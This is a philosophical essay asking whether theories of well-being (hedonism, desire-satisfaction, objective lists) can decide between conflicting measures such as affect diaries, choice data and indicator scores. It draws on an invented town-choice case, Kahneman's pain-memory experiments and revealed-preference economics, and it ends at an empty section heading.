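# Can a theory of well-being decide between conflicting measures of what people want?

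## Three theories of well-being and three ways of measuring what people want

Well-being, as philosophers use the word, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Economists, psychologists and governments try to measure it by asking people how they feel, watching what they choose or pay for, and recording conditions such as health, schooling and friendship. These measures sometimes conflict. What a person chooses may not leave them feeling best, and an outsider's list of what is good for them may match neither their choices nor their feelings. Philosophers have rival theories of what well-being is, and each of the three best known seems to support a different kind of evidence. Finding the right theory might therefore settle a conflict between measures, but people may dispute the theory for the same reasons they dispute the measure.

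The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* defines the term as what is non-instrumentally good for a person. "Non-instrumentally" rules out things that help only by leading to something else. The philosopher Chris Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, gives house fires and clean water as examples. A fire usually leaves people worse off and clean water leaves them better off, but both do so by causing other events that are bad or good in themselves. "For a person" rules out other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer is a good quality of the painting but isn't good for the painting, and a gift to charity may be morally admirable without making the giver's life go better.

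### What the theories claim

The usual classification comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, who divided the answers into three kinds.

Hedonism is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Pleasure is meant broadly, and Parfit's examples include quenching an intense thirst, solving an intellectual problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, thought a pleasure's value depends mainly on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Parfit doubted that these experiences share any single feel, and suggested that what they have in common is that people want them while having them. On either account of pleasure, the standard attraction of hedonism is that it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who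 never enjoys it.

Desire-satisfaction theory is the view that a life goes well for someone to the extent that they get what they want. A desire is satisfied when the thing wanted happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Suppose a man strongly wants not to be deceived, and his friends deceive him so well that he never finds out. His experience is the same as if they had been honest, but on this theory his life has gone worse. Many people agree that it has, and much of the theory's appeal is that it treats the things people care about beyond their own states of mind as part of their well-being.

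Defenders of the desire theory disagree about which desires count. Parfit rejected the version that counts all of them. Suppose he meets a sick stranger, hopes the stranger recovers, and never hears of them again. On that version, the stranger's recovery would benefit Parfit merely because he had hoped for it. He preferred to count only desires about one's own life, and among those the "global" ones, which are about one's life as a whole or a part of it considered as a whole. Other versions count what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts.

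According to objective-list theory, certain things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's candidates include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. His candidates for things that are bad for a person include betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2020) reports a common argument for such a list, which is that life is too complicated for everything good in it to come down to a single ingredient.

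Desire theories and list theories can agree about every case and still disagree about why something is good or bad for a person. If everyone who knew the facts wanted exactly what is on the list, a desire theorist would still say that deception is bad for people because they do not want it, while a list theorist would say that they do not want it because it is bad for them. Parfit insisted on this difference, which matters for measurement because surveys and prices may show what people want or avoid without showing which explanation is right.

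The philosopher Samuel Clark objects in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being* that the third category of this classification holds whatever does not fit the first two, and that some views straddle the boundaries. Parfit himself discussed one such view, on which something contributes to a person's well-being only if it is good and the person wants or enjoys it. Heathwood thinks the classification covers nearly all theories of well-being if each category is read broadly. The simple forms of the three theories are enough to state the problem about measures.

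### What the measures record

A theory of well-being is a claim about what well-being consists in. A measure is a procedure that ranks or scores options for a person. Someone can accept a theory without trusting a measure, or use a measure without holding a theory. For example, a hedonist may distrust every survey of feelings and remain a hedonist, while a statistician may run such a survey with no view about what makes a life good. Clark warns that what is most worth aiming at in life may not be something that others can observe and measure.

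In practice, it is easy to confuse a theory of well-being with a way of measuring what people want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, desire theories owe their present dominance to welfare economics. Economists found pleasure hard to measure, and harder still to compare between people. This difficulty helped lead them to see well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which choices could reveal.

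**Affect reports.** An affect report is a person's statement of how good or bad they feel at a moment or over a short episode. *Core and extended survey modules* (OECD, 2025) recommends wording for official surveys in the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Interviewers name one feeling at a time, such as happy, worried, calm or sad, and people rate how much they felt it yesterday from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("all of the time"). An analyst can then subtract the average of the five negative items from the average of the four positive ones to get an "affect balance" between −10 and +10. Someone who averages 6 on the positive items and 2 on the negative ones has an affect balance of +4.

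The 0–10 scale measures how much of the day a feeling took up, not how strong it was. Because yesterday may have been unusual for any one respondent, the questions describe populations better than individuals, and the OECD does not consider them suitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. Diaries describe individuals more closely. People write down what they did during the day and rate each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). *Measuring affective components of subjective well-being*, a working paper on official surveys, also favours short diaries and short recall periods, because memory distorts reports of feeling.

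**Choice data** are records of what people pick, buy or give up, from which economists infer their preferences without asking them. The UK government's manual for appraising public spending, *The Green Book* (2026), starts from market prices and, where no usable price exists, turns to indirect methods to estimate a value in money. To value a park, for example, analysts can compare house prices in areas with more and less green space, and treat the difference as what buyers will pay to live near it. For a site with free entry, they can add up the time and money that visitors spend getting there.

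Surveys can also ask people what they would be willing to pay. The answer is again a sum of money, but it is a stated preference, which is what a person says they would choose rather than a choice they have made. The UK government regards such answers as often biased or inconsistent, and tells its analysts to use them only where they have no robust evidence from behaviour.

**Indicator lists.** An indicator list is a set of recorded conditions that analysts score separately and often combine with weights. For example, *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators for judging a country's progress. Those for present well-being cover material conditions and work, health, education, security, social cohesion, the quality of institutions and the environment. They also cover subjective well-being, so the list includes some of what people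 report about themselves. Much of the other data can come from official statistics.

The UN group scores countries, but an analyst could score one person in the same way, by rating each condition from 0 to 1, choosing weights, and taking the weighted average. Someone with 0.9 for health, 0.5 for schooling and 0.4 for friendship scores 0.60 if the three count equally, and about 0.68 if health counts double. The person's circumstances are the same in both cases, so the score depends partly on a decision about what matters more.

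**Life satisfaction.** The most common official question about well-being asks people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole these days, from 0 to 10. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the three pairings of theory and measure. The OECD reports that close to 90% of its member states collect the answers. The UK government uses them to put a money value on policies, and its unit is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year.

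The OECD tells interviewers that the life-satisfaction question is meant to elicit a considered judgement. Although the answer is self-reported, it differs from an affect report because a person can judge that her life is going well in the middle of a miserable week. It also doesn't record choices or outward conditions. Philosophers have not agreed on which theory of well-being the measure fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many psychologists who study life satisfaction are assuming some sort of hedonism. The Happier Lives Institute suggests that one could instead read the answer as a sum of global desires, since people may be satisfied to the extent that life meets their overall wishes for it.

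Clark faults Parfit's scheme for omitting the theory of the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who holds that well-being is satisfaction with one's life that does not rest on fundamental errors about it. On this theory, a woman who is satisfied only because she wrongly believes that her husband adores her is happy but does not have well-being. A researcher could not distinguish her from a woman whose husband does adore her by a 0–10 answer alone.

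### When measures conflict

In an invented case, Mira has lived in three towns and must decide where to settle. A researcher has averaged the feelings she reported in each town, used the rents she accepted and refused to work out how much more she would pay to live in one than in another, and scored her health, training and friendships in each.

| Option | Mean affect (0–10) | Willingness to pay per month, relative to A | Indicator score (0–1) |
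|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 7.0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Town B | 6.0 | 400 | 0.60 |
| Town C | 5.5 | 200 | 0.75 |

She feels best in Town A, her choices favour Town B, and the indicators favour Town C. Town A ranks last on both her choices and the indicators.

Two measures conflict when they rank at least two of the same person's options in opposite orders. Different numbers alone don't make a conflict, since a score of 7.0 for feeling and a score of 0.55 for conditions are not on a common scale. Conflicting measures can still agree about some options. The measures of Mira's feelings and choices both rank B above C, but they rank A differently.

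Some conflicts come from faults that better measurement would remove. Mira may have kept her diary in A only during a sunny fortnight, or agreed to the rent in B before she knew about the noise. Stated and observed preferences can also diverge, but the UK government has a principled way to rank them without a theory of well-being. Both methods try to find out what people really prefer, and the government judges behaviour to be the more reliable sign.

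But suppose the researcher has corrected every such fault and the table stays the same. Mira really does feel best in A, and she knows this but still wants B more. In C she really is healthier, better trained and closer to her friends. People could still disagree about which of these facts bears most on how well her life goes, and a longer diary or a larger sample of rents would not settle that.

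Settling a conflict like this means giving someone who initially trusted one ranking a reason to follow another, and that person must have grounds to accept the reason. A ministry could not do this just by instructing its officials to go by choices in every case. The officials would know what to write in the form, but anyone who thought that Mira would be better off in A would have no new reason to think otherwise.

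An argument begs the question when it rests on a premise that the other side has no reason to accept unless they already accept the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century philosopher, begged the question when he argued that the phrase "good for me" makes no sense. Moore argued that someone who calls pleasure good for them can only mean that the pleasure is good, or that their having it is good. His argument works only if plain "good" can express every judgement of value, which anyone who believes in "good for" denies.

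If hedonism is true and Mira's reports are accurate, A is best for her because she feels best there. But someone who trusts Mira's choices will reply that feeling good is only one of the things she wants, and ask why it should decide the matter. Answering "because well-being is pleasure" assumes the theory that person disputes. A defender of B who replies that well-being is getting what one wants also assumes a disputed theory, as does a defender of C who appeals to the list.

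Hedonism may still be true, and the argument for A may still be valid. An argument that begs the question gives an opponent no reason to accept its conclusion, but convinced hedonists could properly use this one among themselves. For a theory to settle Mira's case for everyone else, its supporters need reasons for it that a person could accept before deciding whether to trust her diary, her rents or her indicator scores.

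## The hedonist case for trusting reports of feeling

If hedonism is true, a researcher who wants to know where Mira is best off has to find out how pleasant her time in each town is. Mira can report her pleasures and pains as she feels them, but a year later she may have forgotten them. The rents she accepted show at most how pleasant she expected each town to be, and she may have been wrong. A hedonist therefore has reason to prefer reports people make while they have a feeling, or soon afterwards.

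This argument combines hedonism, which is a claim about value, with the claim about evidence that people describe their feelings more accurately at the time than they remember them, predict them or reveal them through their choices. Psychologists can test the second claim whether or not hedonism is true.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's influential *Back to Bentham?* (1997) defends measuring feelings directly. It separates two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, which economists infer from those choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or painful the outcome is, which is what Bentham meant by the word. Suppose a man with amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision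 utility for him but very different experienced utility.

Economists have traditionally given two reasons for studying only choices, that feelings are hard to measure and that rational people who care about their feelings will choose what feels best anyway. A hedonist who believed that people choose this well could rely on choice data. Kahneman and colleagues reject both reasons, but they do not endorse hedonism. Their method applies only where a "separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant standard. A hedonist makes that judgment about everything in a person's life, while a non-hedonist might make it about a visit to the dentist but not about a marriage.

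### Adding up moments

A single report covers only a moment, so researchers need a rule for combining reports. Kahneman and colleagues call the pleasantness of a moment its instant utility, and set it at zero when the moment is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They assume that a neutral stretch of time adds nothing to the total, and that making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total. They also assume that replacing one part of a period with a part that has a higher total makes the whole period better, whatever comes before or after that part.

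Given a technical condition about continuity, they prove that these assumptions hold exactly when the total ranks periods by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t. The function v converts readings into amounts of value. It gives 0 for a reading of 0 and never falls as the reading rises. If equal steps on the scale also stand for equal differences in pleasantness, the analyst can do without v and integrate the readings themselves. The total is then the area between the curve of readings and the zero line, with any area below the line counting as negative.

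For example, someone who feels +3 for two hours, −4 for one hour and 0 for three hours has a total of (3 × 2) + (−4 × 1) + (0 × 3) = 2. The total is the same whether the painful hour comes first or last.

The zero point matters when periods differ in length. A two-hour concert at +3 totals 6, and a five-hour walk at +1 totals 5. But suppose the person had marked a mildly pleasant state as zero, so that every reading should be one point higher. The totals become 8 and 10, and the walk now has the higher total. If Mira's researcher compares equal periods in each town, the error doesn't affect the comparison, because it changes all three totals by the same amount.

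The comparison also depends on how readings convert into amounts of pleasure. One hour at +4 totals 4 and three hours at +2 total 6, but if a reading of 4 stands for four times as much pleasure as a reading of 2, the single hour is better. An analyst cannot work out the right conversion from readings that only rank moments.

The order of activities can change how they feel. Someone who played tennis all morning may not enjoy a strenuous walk in the afternoon, while someone who sat at a computer might love it. This seems to contradict the assumption that order makes no difference, but Kahneman and colleagues reply that order matters only by changing how each activity feels, which the readings already record. Their reply does not answer people who think, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which starts well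 and gets worse, even if both contain the same total. These people think order matters even after the analyst has counted every effect on feeling, so better measurement would not change their minds.

Adding up pleasure over time has another consequence that many people reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul who must choose between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only a faint pleasure but can live as long as one likes. If the human life averages +5 and the oyster's life +0.01, the oyster's total is higher once it has lived more than 40,000 years. Some people accept this. John Stuart Mill, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, held instead that some pleasures are better in quality, so that no amount of animal pleasure could match the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Critics have long objected that if a pleasure is better because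 it is nobler, part of its value comes from something other than pleasantness, and that Mill had therefore given up hedonism. If Mill was right, a record of each pleasure's intensity and duration would leave out its quality, which even a hedonist needs to know.

### Recording feelings in daily life

Researchers have developed several ways to collect such records outside the laboratory. Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, describe the experience sampling method, in which participants carry a handheld computer that prompts them several times a day. They immediately report where they are, what they are doing, who they are with and how strongly they have feelings such as happiness, anger or tiredness. The method relies very little on memory, but it is difficult to use with large samples.

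The day reconstruction method is a cheaper substitute. People divide the previous day into episodes in a diary. For each episode, they record the start and end times, what they were doing, where they were and who they were with, and then rate several feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). Unlike the OECD's question about yesterday, the diary records both how strong a feeling was and how long it lasted.

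In an early application, Kahneman and Krueger had 909 employed women in Texas reconstruct one day each. The sample was not random, so the results may not hold for working women in general. To check the method, they compared the women's hourly ratings of tiredness with ratings from a separate experience-sampling study. The two curves were very similar, and both were lowest around noon. The match is reassuring, although people may find it easier to recall when they were tired than when they were worried.

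Kahneman and Krueger summarise such diaries in two ways. Net affect is calculated like the OECD's affect balance, but from the diary's 0–6 ratings. The U-index (U for "unpleasant") is the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An episode counts as unpleasant if its highest-rated negative feeling is rated strictly higher than its highest-rated positive one. Suppose a woman is awake for sixteen hours and rates frustration 4 and happiness 2 during an hour's commute, with no other feeling above 2. If a positive feeling is rated highest in every other episode that day, her U-index is 1/16, or about 6%. The average for the women in Texas was 17.7%.

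| Activity | Net affect | U-index |
|---|---|---|
| Socialising after work | 4.15 | 7.3% |
| Prayer or worship | 3.78 | 10.5% |
| Watching television | 3.65 | 9.5% |
| Housework | 2.99 | 16.1% |
| Childcare | 2.99 | 19.9% |
| Working | 2.68 | 21.1% |
| Morning commute | 2.09 | 28.7% |

The two summaries mostly agree, but prayer does better than television on net affect and worse on the U-index. Some of the women felt very good while praying, and the U-index doesn't measure how good a feeling is. It also counts an hour of agony the same as an hour of slight irritation. Kahneman and Krueger compare it to a poverty rate, which counts the people below a line without showing how far below it they are. The U-index measures something a hedonist cares about, but not the total that Bentham wanted.

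People report enjoying childcare and paid work much less in diaries than in surveys that ask how much they enjoy these activities in general. Kahneman and Krueger think the general question produces answers that are too favourable, because it reminds people that their work and their children are desirable parts of their lives, and they may also feel pressure to say so. A diary limits them to specific events, such as what happened on Tuesday afternoon. But the general answers are too favourable only if the question was about feeling. A mother who says that looking after her children is one of the best things in her life may be telling the interviewer what she values, and she could stand by that answer after reading her own diary.

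### The cold-water experiment

Researchers can record a feeling continuously in a laboratory and compare the record with what people later remember and choose. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues did this with 32 male students.

In the short trial, a student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way with the other hand, but he then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the researchers gradually warmed the water to about 15°C, which most people still find unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials and which hand was used in each. During each trial, the student adjusted a row of lights to show his discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. He expected a third trial, and the experimenter let him choose which of the first two to repeat.

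After 60 seconds the average reading was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. Over the long trial's extra 30 seconds it fell by 2.65, to about 5.7. So the long trial contained all the pain of the short trial plus half a minute of milder pain. Even so, 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose to repeat the long one. When the researchers ran the experiment again with 37 people and no lights, 24 chose the long trial.

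Kahneman and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. On the average readings, this rule gives about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one, so the long trial seems milder. Adding up discomfort over time makes the long trial worse, because its last 30 seconds added about 3.5 point-minutes of discomfort if the reading fell steadily. The differences between students fit the explanation. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial, while 6 of the other 11 chose the short one.

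Daniel Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier later found the same effect in a hospital trial, which Kahneman and colleagues describe in the 1997 paper. The 682 patients were having a colonoscopy, an often painful examination of the bowel. For a randomly chosen half, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after they had finished. This was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what had come just before. The patients who had the extra minute rated the procedure as a whole better than the others did.

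For a hedonist, this is evidence against both memory and choice. The students misremembered which trial had hurt more, and most of them said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. They relied on that memory when they chose. It is hard to dispute the standard they broke, that adding pain to the end of an episode should make it worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) illustrate the idea with a course of painful daily injections, where the difference between nine injections and seven is the pain of two more injections.

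Kahneman and colleagues heard no good reason from the students for their choice, such as wanting a less unpleasant memory. A hedonist would have had to take that reason seriously, since unpleasant memories are also experiences and belong in the total. One student, after comparing the lengths of the two trials, muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that anyone would have kept his hand in the water if the experimenter had offered him a towel after 60 seconds.

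The experiment gives more reason to distrust choices than to accept hedonism. A desire theorist can also say that the students made a mistake, because they presumably wanted less pain and chose more. In unpublished studies that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people who directly compared a short and a long record of discomfort almost always preferred the one with less pain. The students therefore seem to have chosen against a preference they would have confirmed themselves. Mira, by contrast, knows that she feels best in Town A and still wants to live in Town B, so correcting her memory would not change her choice. The experiments also covered only short episodes in which people sat passively through something unpleasant, which is not much like choosing a town.

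Even for short episodes, it isn't obvious whose judgement a doctor should follow. Kahneman and colleagues expected that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a later memory, but that patients who had been through both versions of a procedure would generally ask for the longer one again. They suggested there might be no straightforward answer about which preference should prevail. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, treats the case as a moral problem for doctors, while Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that it poses no serious ethical dilemma. A strict hedonist would end the procedure promptly, unless a less unpleasant memory spared the patient more distress later, for instance by making them willing to return for a check-up they needed.

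### Doubts about the reports themselves

The case so far assumes that people know what they are feeling at the time, and *Back to Bentham?* does not question this. As *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* points out, Kahneman thinks people can be wrong about how happy they were over a period, but only because they can misremember how they felt at moments within it.

In *Do we know how happy we are?*, the philosopher Dan Haybron goes beyond doubts about memory and argues that research relying on people's reports of their feelings may be systematically misleading. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues against the traditional view, which he finds in Descartes and Hume, that people can at least know the basic features of their current experience. For example, someone who works beside a humming machine may realise only when it stops how tense it had made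 them. If a researcher had asked an hour earlier, they would have said they felt fine.

Random errors like this will tend to cancel out over many reports, but systematic ones could put options in the wrong order. Suppose Town A has a constant low noise that makes Mira tense in a way she has stopped noticing. Her average of 7.0 there would be too high, and Town B might actually be more pleasant. This would not count against hedonism, but it would make her diary poor evidence of her pleasure. Her rents would be no better as evidence, because she would have relied on the same mistaken impression when deciding what to pay.

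Defenders of the reports can point to physical evidence. Kahneman and Krueger cite a study in which 228 people rated their happiness every 20 minutes during a working day while researchers measured their cortisol, a hormone linked to the risk of high blood pressure. Happier people had less cortisol, with an average difference of 32% between the happiest and least happy fifths. So the ratings carry some information about the body, although the correlation would still appear if they contained a good deal of error. Better interviewing might reduce that error. Lapping-Carr, Krumm and colleagues, in *Introspection in Emotion Research*, suggest that people may describe their feelings more accurately if the researcher keeps them to one specific moment, sets aside assumptions about what they must have felt, and repeats the exercise.

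Careful interviewing would not satisfy someone who thinks happiness is more than momentary feeling. Haybron (2022), in *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, defends the view that happiness consists substantially in dispositions, such as being prone to a relaxed or cheerful mood. A cheerful person can have a bad afternoon, and asking her a few times that afternoon how she feels would not reveal her temperament. The hedonist can answer that a disposition matters only because of the feelings it produces, which would be recorded if she were asked often enough. People who think the disposition matters in itself will not accept that answer, because they disagree with the hedonist about what is valuable.

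Reports of feeling may also be hard to compare because people use rating scales differently. Kahneman and Krueger imagine two men, Jim and Tim. Jim says he is "very satisfied" and Tim says he is only "satisfied", but Tim may just avoid superlatives, so his 4 could describe the same feeling as Jim's 6. Kahneman and Krueger designed the U-index to avoid this problem. It depends only on which feeling a person rates highest within an episode, so it doesn't matter if Tim uses the numbers from 2 to 4 while Jim uses the whole scale. This works as long as each man applies the same standard to his good and bad feelings. It fails if Tim plays down his anger but not his happiness. The index also ignores intensity, so a hedonist who adopts it for the sake of comparability leaves out part of what matters under hedonism.

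Some evidence suggests that people use the scales in similar ways. Women in the Texas study who slept less reported more tiredness throughout the day. In the earlier colonoscopy research that Kahneman and colleagues report, an observer estimated the pain of 53 patients every minute. The average of the observer's highest and last estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings, which would be surprising if each patient meant something different by the numbers. But pain and tiredness are simple cases. Fumagalli (2022), in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, objects that nothing guarantees that people use the scales comparably. He worries more that people judge their experiences by standards that change from one situation to another and depend partly on how they think they ought to feel.

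This matters even when only one person is involved. Mira's habits of speech don't affect a comparison between her own towns, since they are the same in both. But if she moved to Town B with high hopes, she might give a 6 there to an evening she would have called a 7 in Town A. That one-point shift would be as large as the whole difference between the two towns in her diary. *Back to Bentham?* assumes that a person's scale stays fixed between the periods compared, and its authors concede that this is unlikely when the situations are radically different.

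The last difficulty is what "pleasure" means. If pleasures share no single feel, as Parfit suspected, hedonists need another account of what makes them pleasures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they can adopt whichever account is most plausible, and refers to the philosopher Fred Feldman, who treats pleasure as an attitude. On his account, to take pleasure in something is to enjoy it or be pleased about it, whatever sensations come with it.

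What the survey should ask depends partly on which account of pleasure a hedonist accepts. Suppose a cave diver rates "worried" at 5, "enjoying myself" at 4, and every other feeling lower. The U-index counts her dive as unpleasant. A hedonist who thinks of pleasure as enjoyment could disagree, because the diver was enjoying the dive, and could say that "worried" should not have been on the list. Kahneman and Krueger acknowledge that there is no formal procedure for choosing the adjectives. Prompts could also miss pleasures of this kind. A father may be pleased all day that his son has recovered from an illness, but if the prompt comes while he is stuck in traffic, he may report only frustration.

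## The desire-satisfaction case for trusting choices

Mira knows that she feels best in Town A, but she would pay 400 a month more to live in Town B. A desire theorist can accept every entry in her diary and still conclude that B is best for her, because it is the town she most wants to live in. The argument for measuring her well-being by her choices goes like this:

1. A person's life goes better to the extent that they get what they want.
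2. When a person can afford several options, they choose the one they want most.
3. So the option they choose is the best for them of those they could afford.

Step 1 is the desire theory. Step 2 is a claim about behaviour, and it is most plausible when choosing one thing means giving up another. Someone can wish for a garden, a short commute and a low rent all at once, and a list of her wishes wouldn't show which she would give up for the others. When Mira signs a lease in B, she gives up A and whatever the extra rent would have bought.

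Many economists accept step 1 because they think people should be the judges of their own lives. The economist John Harsanyi called this the principle of preference autonomy. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, defend a similar principle with the case of Philippe, who prefers his present situation to the one a new policy would put him in. If a planner scores the new situation higher, she replaces Philippe's judgement about his own life with hers.

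Not everyone who relies on choices accepts step 1. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* cites A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist who thought that welfare consists of states of consciousness and that money could measure these only through people's desires. Others also treat preferences only as evidence of well-being.

### From choices to a ranking

Economists say that a person reveals a preference for one option over another by choosing it when both are available. Paul Samuelson started this line of research in 1938. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson wanted to rebuild the theory of demand from observable choices alone.

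His basic rule is that if a person buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they should not buy the second when they could have afforded the first. Suppose Mira spends her leisure budget on concerts and restaurant meals. Bundle X is four concerts and two meals, and bundle Y is two concerts and four meals.

| Month | Price of a concert | Price of a meal | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Mira buys |
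|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10 | 5 | 50 | 40 | X |
| April | 5 | 10 | 40 | 50 | Y |

In March she spends 50 on bundle X when she could have had bundle Y for 40, so she seems to prefer X. In April she spends 50 on Y when she could have had X for 40, so she seems to prefer Y. If she always prefers more of both goods, no fixed ranking of the bundles can explain both purchases.

Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger rule, which also excludes longer cycles of choices, has the same implications for demand as the theory that people maximise utility. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of consistent purchases. An economist can therefore work out a ranking from what a person has bought and use it to predict what they would choose at other prices.

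Choices that seem inconsistent need not be mistakes. Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which someone drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. Her choices are consistent if "tea before a meeting" and "tea on a relaxed day" are different options. Mira's purchases might also make sense if a friend who loves restaurants was visiting in April. But if an economist could always add another circumstance to the description, no two purchases would ever be inconsistent, and the economist could learn nothing about other months from a choice made in one. So somebody has to decide which differences between situations matter to the person choosing.

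We can infer people's preferences from their choices, even consistent ones, only if we know what they believed. In another example that Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. He doesn't want a spoonful of wasabi, although he chose one.

Some economists avoid this problem by defining a preference as just a pattern in a person's choices. Step 2 of the argument is then true by definition, but step 1 becomes much harder to believe, because it would imply that getting the wasabi was good for Sam simply because he picked it. Beck objects to the definition for another reason. Economists often cite preferences to explain choices, and a choice cannot explain itself.

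### From a ranking to amounts

Consistent choices can show that Mira ranks B above A, but a government deciding whether to fund something also needs to know how much people prefer it. A person's willingness to pay for a change is the most money they would give up to get it. If a flat in A costs 700 a month, and Mira would pay at most 1,100 for a similar flat in B, her willingness to pay to live in B rather than A is 400 a month. If living in B cost exactly that much more, she would be indifferent between the two towns.

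Willingness to pay is less useful for comparing people, because it depends on how much money they have. A rich tenant might offer 500 a month for a sea view while a poor tenant who longs for it just as much can offer only 50. Equivalent income is an attempt to make such comparisons while still respecting each person's preferences. It is the income that a person would find exactly as good as their actual situation if everything else in their life were at some fixed reference level. For income and health, the definition is

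(y\*, h\*) ~ (y, h)

where y is the person's actual income, h is their actual health, h\* is the reference level of health, and "~" means that the person is indifferent between the two combinations. The equivalent income is y\*. Economists usually set the reference at the best level, in which case y\* is actual income minus what the person would pay to reach it.

Suppose Ana and Ben have equally bad backs. Ana earns 2,000 a month and would give up at most 500 of it for perfect health, so her equivalent income is 1,500. Ben earns 1,800 and would give up at most 100, so his is 1,700. On this measure Ben is better off than Ana, even though he earns less, because his back matters less to him.

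The result depends on the reference level. If the economist used a bad back as the reference instead of perfect health, neither would have to pay anything to reach it. Their equivalent incomes would equal their actual incomes, and Ana would rank higher, with 2,000 against 1,800. Their behaviour doesn't show which reference is right.

Comparisons between one person's own options do not have this problem. Adler and Decancq require any preference-based measure to satisfy what they call the Deference Principle. If w(a, R) is the well-being of someone with circumstances a and preferences R, then

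w(a, R) ≥ w(a\*, R) exactly when that person likes a at least as much as a\*.

Equivalent income satisfies this principle at any reference level, as long as people always prefer more income to less, so Mira's towns would keep the same order. But people can't buy perfect health, so economists often have to ask them in surveys what they would give up for it.

### Which desires count

Heathwood imagines wanting a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. An economist who watched him buy it would conclude that he prefers having the pie to keeping his money, and step 1 would then imply that the pie is good for him.

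Harsanyi dealt with such cases by counting only a person's "true preferences", the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. Adler and Decancq call this kind of correction "laundering" and acknowledge that economists have to decide which corrections to make.

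Heathwood points out that a desire theorist need not correct the pie-eater's preferences. Eating the pie satisfies one desire but will frustrate many others, such as his desires not to be ill and to go hiking the next day. A simple desire theorist can therefore agree that the pie is bad for him overall and still hold that getting something he badly wanted was good in itself. This reply may save the simple theory, but it doesn't make his purchase better evidence of what is good for him, because the economist still sees him choose an option that is worse for him than the alternative.

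Idealised preferences can also be too remote from the person. Heathwood takes an example from the philosopher James Griffin, who had no taste for caviar but might have wanted it if he had fully appreciated what it is like. Giving caviar to the actual Griffin would not benefit him. Many philosophers therefore ask what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual, uninformed person. But the informed Griffin might despise his ignorant counterpart and wish him ill. Requiring the informed version to want what is good for the actual person would make the theory circular, because it would explain what is good for someone in terms of what is good for them.

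Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, avoids such extreme idealisation. He counts the preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgement about their options, and he allows for some gaps and inconsistencies. Mira's preference for B probably meets this standard, because she has lived in all three towns and knows how she felt in each.

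People also often choose something for reasons other than their own good, and more information would not solve this problem. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo discusses Jill, who drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband she would stay sober. We can naturally say that she would prefer wine, but also that, given her promise, she prefers water. Fanciullo explains this with Heathwood's distinction between genuine and merely behavioural desires. A person has a genuine desire for something when they are attracted to it or excited about it, and a merely behavioural desire when they are only disposed to get it. Someone who dreads the dentist but goes anyway has a behavioural desire to go and a genuine desire not to.

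On Fanciullo's account, choices follow a person's behavioural preferences, but well-being depends on their genuine ones. Step 1 of the argument is plausible only if "want" refers to genuine preferences, and step 2 only if it refers to behavioural ones, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose Mira has promised to live near her sick mother in B. She might pay the extra 400 a month out of duty while longing to be back in A, and she would sign the same lease as someone who loves B. Laundering her preferences would not help, because a fully informed and rational person can also keep a promise even when it makes her worse off.

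### What behaviour leaves open

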